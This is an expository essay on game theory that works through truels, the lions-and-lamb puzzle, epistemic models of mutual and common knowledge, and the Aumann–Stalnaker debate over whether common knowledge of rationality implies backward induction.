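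If the duel lasts one round, Charles would use the last turn to shoot Alice. Bob would rather survive with Alice than with Charles, so he shoots Charles before Charles can fire. Alice only needs to fire into the air for her and Bob to survive.

If a round is added at the start and everyone is still alive when Charles's turn comes in it, he knows that Bob will kill him in the next round. He cannot save himself, because whoever he spares will shoot him, but he can choose who wins. He would shoot Alice so that Bob wins. Bob would therefore be happy to wait. Alice, who moves first, can see that she will die whatever she does and that Bob will win if she waits. She shoots Bob because she dislikes him more, and Charles then shoots her and wins.

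With three rounds, Charles can safely wait, since he wins the two-round game. Bob then cannot survive, so he would shoot Charles and leave Alice as the winner. Alice therefore waits. With four rounds, Charles wins again. From two rounds upwards, Charles wins when the number of rounds is even and Alice wins when it is odd.

Brams and Kilgour call this dependence on odd and even the parity problem. They take it as a sign that backward induction is not robust, but they do not think it brings any basic principles into conflict. The problem is narrower in this truel than among the lions. There are eight ways for the three players each to pick the opponent they dislike more, and the winner alternates in only one. In six, one player is picked by nobody and wins whenever there are at least two rounds. In the remaining one, Bob always wins.

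### When nobody knows which round is last

In all these truels with a known number of rounds, Bossert and colleagues find that somebody shoots and that all the shooting happens in the first two rounds, even if there are a thousand. With no limit on the number of rounds, three perfect marksmen may never fire, because each can always expect to be shot at in return.

Brams and Kilgour are more interested in games between these two cases, which will certainly end but have no known last round. They call this the uncertainty problem. Their players always shoot from the start if the number of rounds has an upper limit, but may never shoot if it has none, even though the game is sure to end.

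Suppose the game continues after each turn with a fixed probability q. Let surviving with one opponent be worth 1, surviving with both be worth s, and dying be worth 0. A player who shoots survives only if the game stops before the other opponent can reply, so shooting is worth 1 − q. Holding fire is worth s if nobody else shoots. Peace is therefore an equilibrium whenever q is at least 1 − s. With s = 1/2 and q = 0.9, shooting is worth 0.1 and holding fire is worth 0.5, so this game can be peaceful, unlike the thousand-round game, even though it lasts only ten turns on average.

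The results differ because everyone in a thousand-round game can recognise the last turn. A player on that turn can shoot without fear of a reply, and the reasoning works back from there. The uncertain game also has a last turn, but nobody knows it is the last when it comes. The results do not contradict each other, but it can be hard to decide which game better models a real conflict. People can be sure that a rivalry will end within a thousand years and still be unable to name a moment after which retaliation is impossible. *Truel in the Sun* (2020) reports that Kilgour and Brams consider the deterrent effect of an indefinite number of rounds one of the more robust findings about truels.

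Even a duel can be peaceful if both players care only about staying alive. *On the Nash Equilibria of a Simple Discounted Duel* (2023) cites a remark by the computer scientist Donald Knuth that if one player passes, the other does not need to shoot to survive. Alice and Bob fought to the end in the earlier duel because each wanted to be the only survivor.

Banerjee, Markovich and Seccia (2019), in *The Endgame*, find a similar jump in a contest where two players try to outscore each other and choose at each moment how hard to attack. If they know when the contest will end, their best play changes as the end approaches. If there is always some chance, however small, that it will stop, their best play depends on the score but not on the time. The paper applies this to Afghanistan, where Taliban attacks spiked after President Obama announced in December 2009 that American troops would start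 to leave in July 2011. But in the same speech Obama announced that 33,000 more troops would go there first, which could also explain heavier fighting, so the case is weak evidence for the theory.

For the lions, the equivalent problem is not knowing how many others are in line. Suppose they all know that there are either nine or ten, with equal probability, and no lion can see those behind it. A tenth lion, if there were one, would eat if it got a turn. The ninth would therefore have an even chance of surviving a meal, and would eat only if going hungry were worth less than half as much as eating safely, on the earlier scale where death is worth 0. The choices alternate back to the front, so the first lion does whatever the ninth would do. The lamb's fate now depends on how much the lions mind hunger, which did not matter when they knew their number and were sure how the others would act.

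If there is no upper limit on the number of lions, even this may not determine which lions eat. Suppose every lion puts the chance of another one behind it at q, and going hungry is worth r. If q is less than 1 − r, every lion eats, because the risk is worth taking even if any lion behind it is certain to eat. If q is greater than 1 − r, there is an equilibrium in which the odd-numbered lions eat and the even-numbered ones decline, and another in which they do the opposite. As with the endless line, backward induction cannot rule out either one.

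### Lions in a ring

In the ring game of Dufwenberg and Van Essen, the lions surround the lamb and choose at the same time whether to pounce. A random draw among those that pounce decides which one eats. After each round, the others learn which lion ate but not which others tried.

Backward induction gives the same odd-even pattern as in the line. With three lions, all three pounce in the first round, one of them eats, and the other two leave that lion alone.

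The line and the ring differ when lions make mistakes. Suppose again that each of the other lions independently follows the solution with probability p. In a line, a lion that eats is at risk only from the next lion. In a ring of three, it is safe only if both of the others hold back, which happens with probability p². With the usual payoffs of 8, 4 and 0, eating is worth 8p² on average, which beats a sure 4 only if p is above about 0.71.

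The true threshold is higher, because other lions' mistakes also make waiting more attractive. A lion that has not eaten by the second round and holds back gets 4 if the other remaining lion also holds back. If the other lion pounces by mistake, the waiting lion can eat it in the last round with no lion left to threaten it, and gets 8. Reaching the second round without having eaten is therefore worth 4p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 4p, or about 4.9 when p is 0.77. Dufwenberg and Van Essen account for this and the random draw, and get a threshold of about 0.77, compared with 1/2 for the line.

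A fourth lion does not change the threshold. All four lions should hold back in the first round, which requires less confidence in the others. If one eats anyway, the remaining three face the same choice as in the three-lion game. With five lions the threshold rises to 0.86, because the first to eat needs all four of the others to hold back.

The threshold must keep rising in larger rings with an odd number of lions. A lion can always get at least 4 by never pouncing, so it should pounce in the first round only if the chance that all the others will then hold back is at least one half. For eleven lions, this requires p above 0.93.

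## How much the players must know about one another

Even when both lions are rational, one may eat the other. If lion 1 thinks lion 2 will probably hold back, it eats the lamb, and lion 2 then eats lion 1. Each lion does what is best for it given its beliefs. For lion 1 to decline the lamb, as the backward solution requires, it must also know something about lion 2. Capretta (2007), in *Common Knowledge as a Coinductive Modality*, criticises an earlier computer-checked treatment of backward induction for concluding that the players' rationality is enough even if they don't know that the others are rational. Capretta calls that conclusion plainly false and suspects that the treatment's axioms were too strong.

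Longer lines need more knowledge, some of it about what other lions know. Counting how much requires an exact meaning for "know".

### Knowledge as a set of possible states

Game theorists usually start from a list of possible states. A state describes everything that matters to the problem, including what each player knows. One state is the actual one, and each player can rule out some of the others but not all.

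Suppose three lions are in line, and lion 3 hit its head yesterday. While dazed, it would turn down a safe meal even though it would rather eat. Lion 1 has watched lion 3 all night and knows whether it has recovered, but does not know whether lion 2 was looking. There are three states:

- a: lion 3 has recovered, and lion 2 saw it recover.
- b: lion 3 has recovered, but lion 2 did not see it.
- c: lion 3 is still dazed.

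Lion 1 cannot tell a from b, but it can tell both from c, so it divides the states into two groups, {a, b} and {c}. Lion 3 has the same groups, if it can tell whether it is dazed. Lion 2's groups are {a} and {b, c}, because if it saw no recovery, it cannot tell whether there was one. Such a division is called a partition. A player knows a fact in a given state if the fact is true in every state in the same group. In state b, for example, lion 1 knows that lion 3 is rational, because that is true in both a and b. Lion 2 does not know this, because it cannot rule out c, where lion 3 is not rational.

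This idea of knowledge has demanding requirements, and real people don't fully meet any of them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) explains, nobody can know something false, and players always know what they know, what they don't know, and everything that follows logically from what they know.

### From mutual to common knowledge

A fact is mutual knowledge of order 1 if everyone knows it, and of order 2 if everyone knows that everyone knows it. Higher orders continue in the same way. If E is the set of states where the fact is true, let K(E) be the set of states where everyone knows it. Mutual knowledge of order k then holds in the states

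Kᵏ(E) = K(Kᵏ⁻¹(E)), with K⁰(E) = E.

The fact is common knowledge in a state if that state belongs to Kᵏ(E) for every k.

In the example, lion 3 is rational in states a and b, so E = {a, b}. State a is the only state in which everyone knows that lion 3 is rational, so K(E) = {a}. K²(E) is empty because lion 1 cannot tell a from b and so never knows that lion 2 knows this. In state a, lion 3's rationality is mutual knowledge of order 1 but not of order 2.

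*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976) defines common knowledge in a way that avoids checking infinitely many orders of knowledge one at a time. Two states are linked if some player cannot tell them apart. A fact is common knowledge in a state if it is true in every state that a chain of links can reach from there. Lion 1 cannot tell a from b, and lion 2 cannot tell b from c. Lion 3 is dazed in c, which can be reached from all three states, so lion 3's rationality is not common knowledge in any of them.

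Lion 3's recovery would have been common knowledge if the other two lions had watched it happen while they could see each other watching. Pacuit and Roy (2012), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, call an event self-evident if everyone knows about it whenever it happens. A fact is common knowledge exactly when a self-evident event that implies it has happened. This is also why finite minds might have common knowledge. David Lewis's *Convention* (1969), which gave the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge, treats the endless levels as a chain of implications, not as steps that anyone has to think through.

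According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, work by Friedell predates both Aumann's and Lewis's, though Aumann often gets the credit for the first finite method of generating all the levels. Lewis later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate because what he had defined need not be knowledge or even true.

### Counting the levels

The last lion in line eats whatever it thinks of the others, so it only has to be rational itself. Each lion further forward needs one more level of knowledge than the lion behind it. With four lions, the requirements are:

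| Lion | What it must know about the others' rationality | Nested levels |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | nothing | 0 |
| 3 | lion 4 is rational | 1 |
| 2 | lion 3 is rational and knows that lion 4 is rational | 2 |
| 1 | lion 2 is rational and knows that lion 3 is rational and knows that lion 4 is rational | 3 |

For four lions, the longest chain is therefore that lion 1 knows that lion 2 knows that lion 3 knows that lion 4 is rational. With N lions, lion 1 needs N − 1 levels of knowledge. If lion 1 is also rational, the last row is enough for the whole solution, because whatever a lion knows is true, so the other rows follow from the last one.

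Balkenborg and Winter (1997), in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, call this condition forward knowledge of rationality. They prove that it implies the backward solution in finite games of perfect information where each player moves once and no player gets the same payoff at two endings. The lions' game has ties, but no lion has to choose between tied endings.

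They also prove that any condition on the players' rationality and knowledge that guarantees the backward solution must imply forward knowledge of rationality. This holds only for conditions that work in every game with the same order of moves, whatever the payoffs. A weaker condition can be enough in a particular game. For example, if the lions minded hunger more than death, each would eat regardless of what it expected the next lion to do, so their own rationality would be enough.

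Forward knowledge is much weaker than mutual knowledge of the same order. For four lions, mutual knowledge of order 3 means that all 64 chains of three lions hold, including "lion 4 knows that lion 2 knows that lion 4 knows that everyone is rational". The solution needs only the chain "lion 1 knows that lion 2 knows that lion 3 knows that everyone is rational", so the result is the same even if lion 4 thinks the other three are irrational.

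David Hume described the two-player case in 1740, long before game theory. Two farmers have corn that ripens at different times, and each could use the other's help. The farmer whose corn ripens later refuses to help first, because she expects nothing in return once her neighbour's harvest is in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge*, she has to know that her neighbour is rational and understands the situation, but he need not know either of these things about her.

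The chains of knowledge become more complicated when players move more than once. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or let it continue. In a version with four turns, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the first player, Alan, must know that the second, Fiona, knows that Alan knows that Fiona is rational. No lion needs to know what another lion knows about it, because each lion makes its only choice before the next one chooses.

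### Why puzzles assume common knowledge

Any finite line of lions needs only finitely many levels of knowledge, but no single number of levels is enough for every line. Common knowledge is enough for all of them, which makes it convenient for a puzzle about lines of any length, and The Conversation assumes it for this sort of question. Aumann's *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) proves that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward induction outcome in games of perfect information generally, though the meaning of this result is disputed.

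Other popular versions assume too little if taken literally. In The Incidental Economist's version, the first of ten cannibals needs nine levels, but the puzzle states only one. In the XRDS version, the first of a hundred lions needs 99, but the puzzle doesn't explicitly state any. Readers probably supply the missing levels without noticing, by imagining that all the players have heard the puzzle read out together.

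The philosopher Harvey Lederman argues that people can never have common knowledge. If he is right, the difference between many levels of knowledge and all of them matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example in which Alice and Bob both look at a toy boat whose mast is 300 cm tall. They seem to have common knowledge that it is taller than 100 cm. But people judge heights only roughly, so for all Alice knows, the mast looks 299 cm tall to Bob. If it did, then for all Bob knew, it would look 298 cm tall to Alice, and so on down to 100 cm, so they would not have common knowledge after all. Immerman replies that the argument fails if Alice and Bob can rule out some of the heights in between, for example because they know that nobody has a mast of that size.

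Even if Lederman is right, Alice and Bob still have well over a hundred levels of mutual knowledge, because the chain in the example takes about 200 steps to reach 100 cm. If the lions knew as much about one another's rationality, a line of a hundred could still solve the puzzle.

Some other problems do need every level of knowledge. In Ariel Rubinstein's e-mail game, two people gain if they both switch to a new action, but a person who switches alone loses. Their computers confirm each message automatically, and any message may get lost. Each confirmation that arrives adds a level of knowledge, but neither person switches, however many arrive. A person who gets no reply to their last message can't tell whether the message or the reply was lost, so some doubt always remains. In the lion game, the chain of doubts ends at the last lion, because there is no lion behind it.

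### What happens when one level is missing

The first of three lions needs to know more than that the other two are rational. Suppose that the actual state in the earlier example is a and that lions 1 and 2 are rational in every state. Lion 1 then knows that all three lions are rational, and lion 2 would in fact leave lion 1 alone. By backward induction, lion 1 should eat the lamb. But lion 1 cannot rule out state b, in which lion 2 does not know that lion 3 has recovered.

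Suppose the lions agree that states a, b and c had chances of 20, 30 and 50 per cent before anyone looked. In state b, lion 2 can rule out only a, so it puts the chance that lion 3 is still dazed at 50/80, or 62.5 per cent. If eating lion 1 is worth 8 when lion 3 is dazed and 0 when it isn't, eating would be worth 5 on average. Declining would be worth 4, so lion 2 would eat.

Lion 1 can rule out only c, so it puts the chance of a at 20/50, or 40 per cent. Eating the lamb is worth 3.2 to it on average, so it takes the sure 4 and declines. The lamb survives in a line of three rational lions. (This assumes that lion 2 would not take lion 1's eating as a sign that lion 3 had recovered. What players should believe after a surprising move is a separate problem.)

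The missing level saves the lamb only when r, the value of going hungry, is between 0.4 and 0.625 on a scale where eating safely is worth 1 and dying is worth 0. If r is below 0.4, a 40 per cent chance of safety is good enough for lion 1, and it eats. If r is above 0.625, lion 2 would decline even in state b, because a 62.5 per cent chance that lion 3 is dazed is too low to risk its life on. Lion 1 can work this out, so it eats in this case too.

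Balkenborg and Winter use Aumann's lenient definition of rationality, which ignores probabilities. Lion 1 would be rational under that definition whether it ate or declined, because it is not certain that either choice is worse. Their theory therefore does not predict what lion 1 will do when the level is missing, and predicting that requires figures like those above.

### The rules, the number of lions and their preferences

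The lions also have to know what game they are playing. Suppose lion 2 has not noticed lion 3 and thinks it is last. Lion 2 would then eat lion 1, so lion 1 should decline to eat, even though it would normally eat when there are three lions. To eat safely, lion 1 must know that lion 2 knows about lion 3.

Knowledge of the rules has to go one level deeper than knowledge of rationality. The last of four lions can decide without knowing whether the others are rational, but it must know that it is last and that its meal is therefore safe. So lion 1 must know that lion 2 knows that lion 3 knows that lion 4 knows this. That is four levels of knowledge, compared with three for rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the same difference in a four-turn centipede game.

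Preferences matter in the same way. If lion 3 had lost its appetite instead of hitting its head, it would be rational to turn down a meal, but the other lions' calculations would be unchanged. Balkenborg and Winter report that, as with rationality, players only need to know about the payoffs of those later in the line. Lion 4 does not need to know that lion 1 is afraid of dying. They leave open what the weakest sufficient condition on knowledge of payoffs is.

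### How the blue-eyed islanders differ

Common knowledge is also central to the puzzle of the blue-eyed islanders. Each islander can see everyone's eye colour except their own, and they never discuss eye colour. Anyone who works out that they have blue eyes must leave the island that night. One day a visitor announces in front of everyone that at least one of them has blue eyes. If k islanders have blue eyes, all k leave on the kth night.

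Capretta tells the story with green-eyed Amazons, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy with diners who have barbecue sauce on their faces, but the reasoning is the same. A single blue-eyed islander sees no other blue eyes and leaves on the first night. If there are two, each expects the other to leave on the first night unless there is a second blue-eyed islander. When neither leaves, both realise that their own eyes must be blue, and they leave on the second night. By induction, n blue-eyed islanders all leave on the nth night.

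When at least two islanders have blue eyes (k ≥ 2), everyone already knew before the visitor spoke that somebody did. But this was mutual knowledge only of order k − 1, and the islanders need order k to begin reasoning. With two blue-eyed islanders, each knew that somebody had blue eyes but did not know that the other knew it. The visitor supplies the missing level by speaking in front of everyone. If one of the two were unsure whether the other had heard, that islander could not infer anything from the other's staying on the first night.

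Both puzzles use induction and chains of knowledge, but the islanders must discover a fact that is already settled and hidden from them. They infer it from other people's inaction, which takes k − 1 nights to provide enough evidence. The lions already know the rules, the length of the line and every move so far, and each only has to predict what the next lion will do. They cannot learn from one another's inaction, because the game ends as soon as one declines. Lion 1 can work out the whole solution before anyone moves.

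## Whether common knowledge of rationality implies backward induction

The best-known argument that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward solution is the theorem in Aumann's *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality*. Critics of the theorem mostly accept the proof but dispute what it shows. Joseph Halpern's *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* describes a round table at a 1998 conference where Aumann stated the theorem and Robert Stalnaker then stated its opposite. Each had a correct proof, apparently using the same definitions. The dispute is largely about what it means for a player to be rational on a turn that never comes. This matters for the lions because most of them never get a turn in the backward solution.

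### What the theorem assumes

The theorem is about finite games of perfect information. It uses the states and partitions introduced earlier, and makes five assumptions:

1. Each state fixes a complete plan for every player, including what the player would do at points that play does not reach.
2. Each player's partition determines what that player knows at the start of play. Players always know their own plans.
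3. A player is irrational at a point only if they know that another plan would bring them more from that point on.
4. Every player is rational in this sense at every point where they might have to move, whether or not play gets there.
5. The rationality described in the fourth assumption is common knowledge at the start of play.

It follows that every player's plan agrees with backward induction at every point. *On the Centipede Game* (Aumann, 1998) uses "substantive rationality" to mean being rational even at points that play does not reach.

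The theorem also needs a condition on ties. Aumann assumed that no player gets the same payoff at two endings, and Apt and Simon note that their weaker condition is enough. With three or more lions, the game has ties that violate both conditions. But the proof requires only that no player is ever indifferent between their own moves once everyone else's plans are fixed. Asheim states the condition in this form, and the lions' game meets it.

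In his original paper, Aumann judges a plan by what the player knows at the start. He explains that the theorem also holds if each move is judged by what the player knows when making it, which may seem more natural. In his model, learning that one's turn has come can only add to what one already knew, so it makes a bad move harder to justify. Stalnaker's objection concerns turns that come as a surprise, when a player may instead lose confidence in something they thought they knew.

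### The proof for three lions

If the assumptions hold in the actual state, they also hold in every state that a chain of links can reach from it, because when something is common knowledge, everyone knows that it is. The proof works through these states one lion at a time, starting from the back of the line.

Lion 3 plans to eat in all of them. It knows that if its turn came, it would get 8 by eating and 4 by declining, so planning to decline would be irrational.

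Lion 3 plans to eat in every state that lion 2 considers possible, so lion 2 knows that lion 3 plans to eat. Lion 2 also knows that it would get a payoff of 0 from eating and 4 from declining. Planning to eat would be irrational, so lion 2 plans to decline in all the linked states.

Lion 1 knows this. It would get 8 from eating the lamb and 4 from declining, so it eats. The plans are (eat, decline, eat), as backward induction requires. A longer line of lions needs more steps of the same kind.

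Capretta proved the general theorem in Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof. His version allows only two moves at each point, but this loses no generality, because a player can choose among n moves by making n − 1 two-way choices in a row. He proves that, at each point, it is common knowledge that everyone will follow backward induction from then on, which is what the player moving just before needs to know. The computer check rules out errors in the reasoning, but it cannot show that the assumptions describe rational players well.

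The assumptions are at least consistent with one another, as a model with one state shows. In that state, the three lions plan, in order, to eat, decline and eat. Every lion is rational at its own decision point, and everything true is common knowledge because no lion considers any other state possible.

Even so, the survey *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* lists several papers that find common knowledge of rationality problematic or inconsistent in games where players take turns. Balkenborg and Winter suggest that the contradictions come from what players know about the rationality of earlier moves. If lion 3 got a turn, it would have just seen lion 2 eat a meal that a rational lion would have refused, so it could no longer know that all the lions were rational. Forward knowledge avoids this because it only concerns lions further back.

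### Lions that never get a turn

The proof starts with lion 3's plan, even though lion 3 never moves in the three-lion solution. A weaker assumption is that players are rational only at the points that play reaches. Aumann calls this material rationality and notes that common knowledge of it does not generally lead to the backward induction solution.

In the lion game, common knowledge of material rationality does not guarantee the backward induction outcome. One model has a single state, in which the lions' plans are (decline, eat, eat). This is the earlier Nash equilibrium that depends on lion 2's empty threat. Lion 1 is rational to decline because it knows that lion 2 plans to eat it if it eats the lamb. Lions 2 and 3 never get to move, so they make no irrational choice. Every lion is therefore materially rational, and this is common knowledge, but the lamb survives.

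With three or more lions, material rationality does not determine whether the lamb survives. It survives under plans that begin with (decline, eat), but is eaten under plans that begin with (eat, decline, eat), where lion 2 declines because it rightly fears lion 3. With only two lions, the lamb always survives. If lion 1 ate, lion 2 would get a turn and would have to be rational on it, so lion 1 knows that lion 2 would eat and declines.

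Much of the debate has been about the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop. Aumann proves that in this game, common knowledge of material rationality implies that the first player stops at once. He considers the last point that play could reach in any state compatible with that common knowledge. If this were not the first point, the player who moves just before it would know that the game was about to end and would have done better to end it one move earlier. So play could not have reached that last point.

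This argument does not work for the lion game. When a lion declines to eat and play ends, the lion that ate just before it is fed and safe, so it has no reason to wish it had stopped earlier. The lion game therefore needs the stronger assumption about unreached points, unlike the centipede game.

### Stalnaker's counterexample

Pacuit and Roy present Halpern's version of Stalnaker's counterexample. Ann can stop the game, which gives her and Bob 2 each, or continue. If she continues, Bob can stop, which gives them 1 each, or continue. If he continues, Ann can stop, which gives them nothing, or continue, which gives them 3 each. In the backward induction solution, both players always continue.

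The model has five states:

| State | Ann's first move | Bob's move, if his turn comes | Ann's second move, if her turn comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stop | stop | continue |
| 2 | continue | stop | continue |
| 3 | continue | stop | stop |
| 4 | continue | continue | continue |
| 5 | continue | continue | stop |

Ann always knows which state is actual. Bob does too, except that he cannot tell state 2 from state 3. If state 1 is actual, both of them know it, so everything about it is common knowledge. Ann stops at once in that state, and they get 2 each instead of 3.

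Under Aumann's definition, Bob is irrational in state 1. He knows that Ann would continue on her second turn, so he knows that continuing would give him 3 and stopping only 1. The example therefore does not contradict the theorem as Aumann states it.

Stalnaker asks instead whether Bob would be rational if he actually got a turn. That would require Ann to continue on her first move, which neither of them expects. In the model, the closest state to state 1 where she does so is state 2. There, Bob cannot rule out state 3, in which Ann would stop on her second turn and leave them with nothing. He is no longer certain that continuing is better, so stopping is not irrational. (Nor does this depend on the lenient definition of rationality. Stopping would maximise Bob's average payoff if he thought Ann less than one-third likely to continue.)

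Ann is rational as well. If her second turn came, she would continue and get 3. On her first turn, she knows that Bob would stop if she continued, leaving her with 1, so it is rational for her to stop and take 2. Each player would act rationally at every point if play reached it. This is common knowledge, yet they do not follow backward induction.

Bob's doubt is not very plausible, though. Ann would give up a sure 2 by continuing, and she could gain from this only by reaching the ending worth 3. Her move therefore looks more like a sign that she intends to continue again than that she might stop. The example shows that common knowledge of this kind of rationality permits Bob's doubt, but it doesn't show that a sensible Bob would have it.

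Stalnaker also objects to partitions as a model of what players believe about one another. In *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* (1996), he points out that if players are certain only of what they know in the partition sense, none of their beliefs could turn out to be false, so they would never have a belief to revise. They would be certain only of necessary truths and of their own states of mind. They could believe that another player was rational only if it was impossible for that player to be irrational. Real players usually have a weaker kind of confidence, which a surprise can shake.

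### Two readings of the word "if"

Halpern built a model in which both results are true. For each state and each point in the game, the model selects a closest state. In Pacuit and Roy's presentation, this selection must meet three requirements. Play must reach the point in the selected state. If play already reaches the point in the actual state, the selected state must be the actual one. Finally, the players' plans from that point on must be the same in both states.

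Stalnaker's example meets all three requirements, so they do not guarantee the backward solution. Halpern proves that adding a fourth does. It requires that if a player in the imagined state thinks the others might play a certain way from the point in question onward, the player already considered this possible in the actual state. Stalnaker's example violates this requirement because Bob is sure in state 1 that Ann would continue on her second turn, but in state 2 he thinks she might stop.

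Halpern points out that this requirement is slightly weaker than requiring beliefs about the others to stay the same. A player may become more certain about what the others would do, but may not acquire new doubts. This is enough for the lion proof, because lion 2 declines out of certainty that lion 3 would eat, and the proof only requires lion 2 to remain certain if its turn comes.

Aumann and Stalnaker are therefore answering different questions about Bob. Aumann asks whether Bob's plan is rational given what he knows in the actual state, where his turn never comes, while Stalnaker asks whether Bob's choice would be rational given what he would believe if his turn came.

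Ordinary usage seems to favour Stalnaker. We judge whether a driver would act sensibly if a child ran into the road by what the driver would see then, not by what the driver knows now, when the road is empty. Aumann's reading makes more sense if a plan is a set of instructions that players write before the game and cannot revise. If lion 2 knows that lion 3 would eat it, it would be foolish to leave instructions to eat lion 1, even if it did not expect anyone to use them.

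### Samet on hypothetical knowledge

In *Hypothetical Knowledge and Games with Perfect Information* (1993), the economist Dov Samet objects to including complete plans in the description of a state. He uses a game in which Alice can either stop, which gives both players 2, or let Bob choose between 1 each and 3 each. Suppose that in the only possible state, Alice stops and Bob plans to choose 1 each. The natural explanation is that Alice thinks Bob would behave irrationally if he got a turn. But Bob never gets a turn, and the model lists his plan as a fact about the state without connecting it to what he would know or do if he got one.

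Aumann avoids this problem by defining rationality so that the plan itself is irrational. Samet considers this radically different from judging what people do, because a plan for an unreached turn may never affect anyone's behaviour or payoff.

In Samet's own model, a state fixes only the path of play and what the players think. For each player and each hypothesis, such as "lion 2 gets a turn", the model specifies what the player thinks they would know if the hypothesis were true. If the player already considers the hypothesis possible, what they know stays the same. A plan then consists of what the player thinks they would do at each point if play got there, so it is no longer a separate part of the model.

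Samet finds that if rationality applies only to actual behaviour, common knowledge of rationality is compatible with the path of any Nash equilibrium. Even with common knowledge that each player expects to be rational on their own turns, backward induction does not follow. Lion 1 could know that lion 2 expects to be rational and still think that lion 2 would behave irrationally if it got a turn, because what lion 1 knows about lion 2's present expectations does not determine what lion 1 would think in that hypothetical situation.

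Samet proves that a different condition is enough, which he calls common hypothesis of node rationality. For three lions, it has three parts:

- Lion 1 is rational.
- Lion 1 thinks that if it ate the lamb, lion 2 would be rational.
- Lion 1 thinks that if it ate the lamb, lion 2 would think that lion 3 would be rational if lion 2 ate too.

This condition is a version of forward knowledge for imagined situations. It refers directly only to lion 1's thoughts. If lion 1 eats, the situation it imagined becomes the actual one, and in Samet's model its thoughts about that situation count as knowledge and so are true. Balkenborg and Winter conjecture that the condition is necessary for backward induction in Samet's model as well as sufficient.

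Samet also proves that, oddly, under this condition the players must think that not all of them would be rational if play ever left the backward path. Lion 3 gets a turn only if lion 2 has made a mistake, so lion 2 has to imagine itself acting irrationally and still expect lion 3 to respond rationally. This is not contradictory, because lion 2's mistake need not affect lion 3's rationality. It would be harder to accept if the player who made the mistake then had to act rationally.

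*Counterfactuals in wonderland* (Samet 2005) makes fun of the same feature of Aumann's theorem by comparing his players to Humpty Dumpty. In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, Humpty Dumpty is sure that he will not fall off his wall, and that if he did, the king's horses and men would pick him up again at once. Aumann's players likewise know that nobody will leave the backward induction path, and that if somebody did, common knowledge of rationality would still hold for the rest of the game, however many further deviations followed. Samet traces this to Aumann's definition of rationality, which also covers what players would do in situations that everyone knows will not arise. He accepts that Aumann may define the word this way, so he is objecting to how the theorem describes rationality and not to the proof.

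### Binmore's criticism and Aumann's position

The economist Ken Binmore questioned backward induction in 1987, before Aumann published the theorem. In *Rationality and Backward Induction*, Binmore agrees that Aumann's conclusion follows from his assumptions, but thinks the model leaves out what matters. A rational player stays on the backward-induction path because of what would happen after leaving it. Leaving it would be irrational, so the other players would have evidence of irrationality and would be foolish to ignore it. Binmore therefore wants a model that allows irrational behaviour, because a model that excludes it cannot show how rational players would respond to it.

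According to Binmore, Aumann insists that his conclusions do not cover what players would do if play left the backward-induction path. Binmore replies that these conclusions then cannot show that it is rational to stay on the path either.

This challenge is fair because the proof for three lions depends on what lion 3 would do on a turn that never comes. Aumann's position is still coherent if a plan describes only what a player intends in the actual state. In the states covered by the theorem, lion 3 intends to eat. If lion 2 did eat, some other state would be actual, and the theorem would not apply to it. But lion 2 needs to know what lion 3 would do in that other state, and lion 3's present intentions do not settle this unless lion 3 would keep them after seeing lion 2 eat. The argument therefore needs Halpern's fourth requirement or something like it.

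Aumann disagrees with critics who argue that common knowledge of rationality would no longer hold if Ann failed to stop in the centipede game, so nobody could use it to work out what would follow. He calls their argument unsound and adds that the proof for the centipede game avoids the issue anyway, because it depends only on what players do at points that play reaches. The proof for three or more lions can't avoid the issue, because it needs the assumption about unreached points.

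Binmore also reports that Aumann finds the theorem's conclusion counter-intuitive in some games and attributes this to people not realising how strong the assumptions are. On this view, common knowledge of rationality is an ideal condition, so the theorem does not show that a lion should follow backward induction when it has doubts about the lions behind it, and it does not predict what real players will do. Balkenborg and Winter credit Aumann with pointing out, before he published the theorem, that even a small lack of common knowledge could lead to a very different outcome.

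Binmore does not accept such a sharp break between perfect common knowledge and something very close to it. The earlier example of the lion that hit its head gives Aumann some support here, since a single missing level of knowledge could save the lamb. Binmore also thinks that theorists should not protect their theorems from experiments by saying that the theorems do not apply to real people.

Binmore and Aumann also disagree about whether formal models help. Binmore thinks the analytical issues are easy to see and that elaborate formalism only confuses them. Aumann defends his long proofs by saying that the area is very tricky and that he has made mistakes in it more than once. The round table partly supports Aumann, since two experts had reached opposite conclusions from seemingly identical definitions, and Halpern's model showed exactly where they differed. But Binmore was right that the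 main difficulty is choosing the model rather than analysing it correctly. In *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012), he argues that Aumann's claim can be justified after all if "knowledge" is suitably reinterpreted.

### What the dispute means for the lions

With two lions, there is nothing to dispute, because a surprise could not change lion 2's mind about a safe meal.

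A game with three lions gives a counterexample like Stalnaker's. Suppose the plans are again (decline, eat, eat) and all three lions know this. If lion 1 ate the lamb anyway, lion 2 would be surprised and might doubt that lion 3 would eat. With payoffs of 8, 4 and 0, lion 2 would be right to eat if it now thought lion 3 more likely than not to decline. Lion 1 knows that lion 2 would react like this, so it declines. Lion 3 would eat if its turn came. Every lion would therefore be rational on its own turn in Stalnaker's sense, and this is common knowledge. The lamb still survives, although the backward induction outcome is that lion 1 eats it.

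The example works only if lion 2 draws a conclusion about lion 3 from something lion 1 did. Bob had stronger evidence in Stalnaker's game, since he was judging Ann's next move by her last one. It is also hard to see why eating the lamb should make lion 1 look foolish. The obvious explanation is that lion 1 expected lion 2 to be too afraid of lion 3 to eat, and that explanation gives lion 2 no reason to think lion 3 is harmless.

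Such an inference is sometimes reasonable, however. Stalnaker notes that one player's choice can be evidence about another's even when neither can influence the other, and credits the point to the philosopher Brian Skyrms. If the lions had all drunk from the same pond, strange behaviour by lion 1 might suggest that something in the water had affected lion 3 too.

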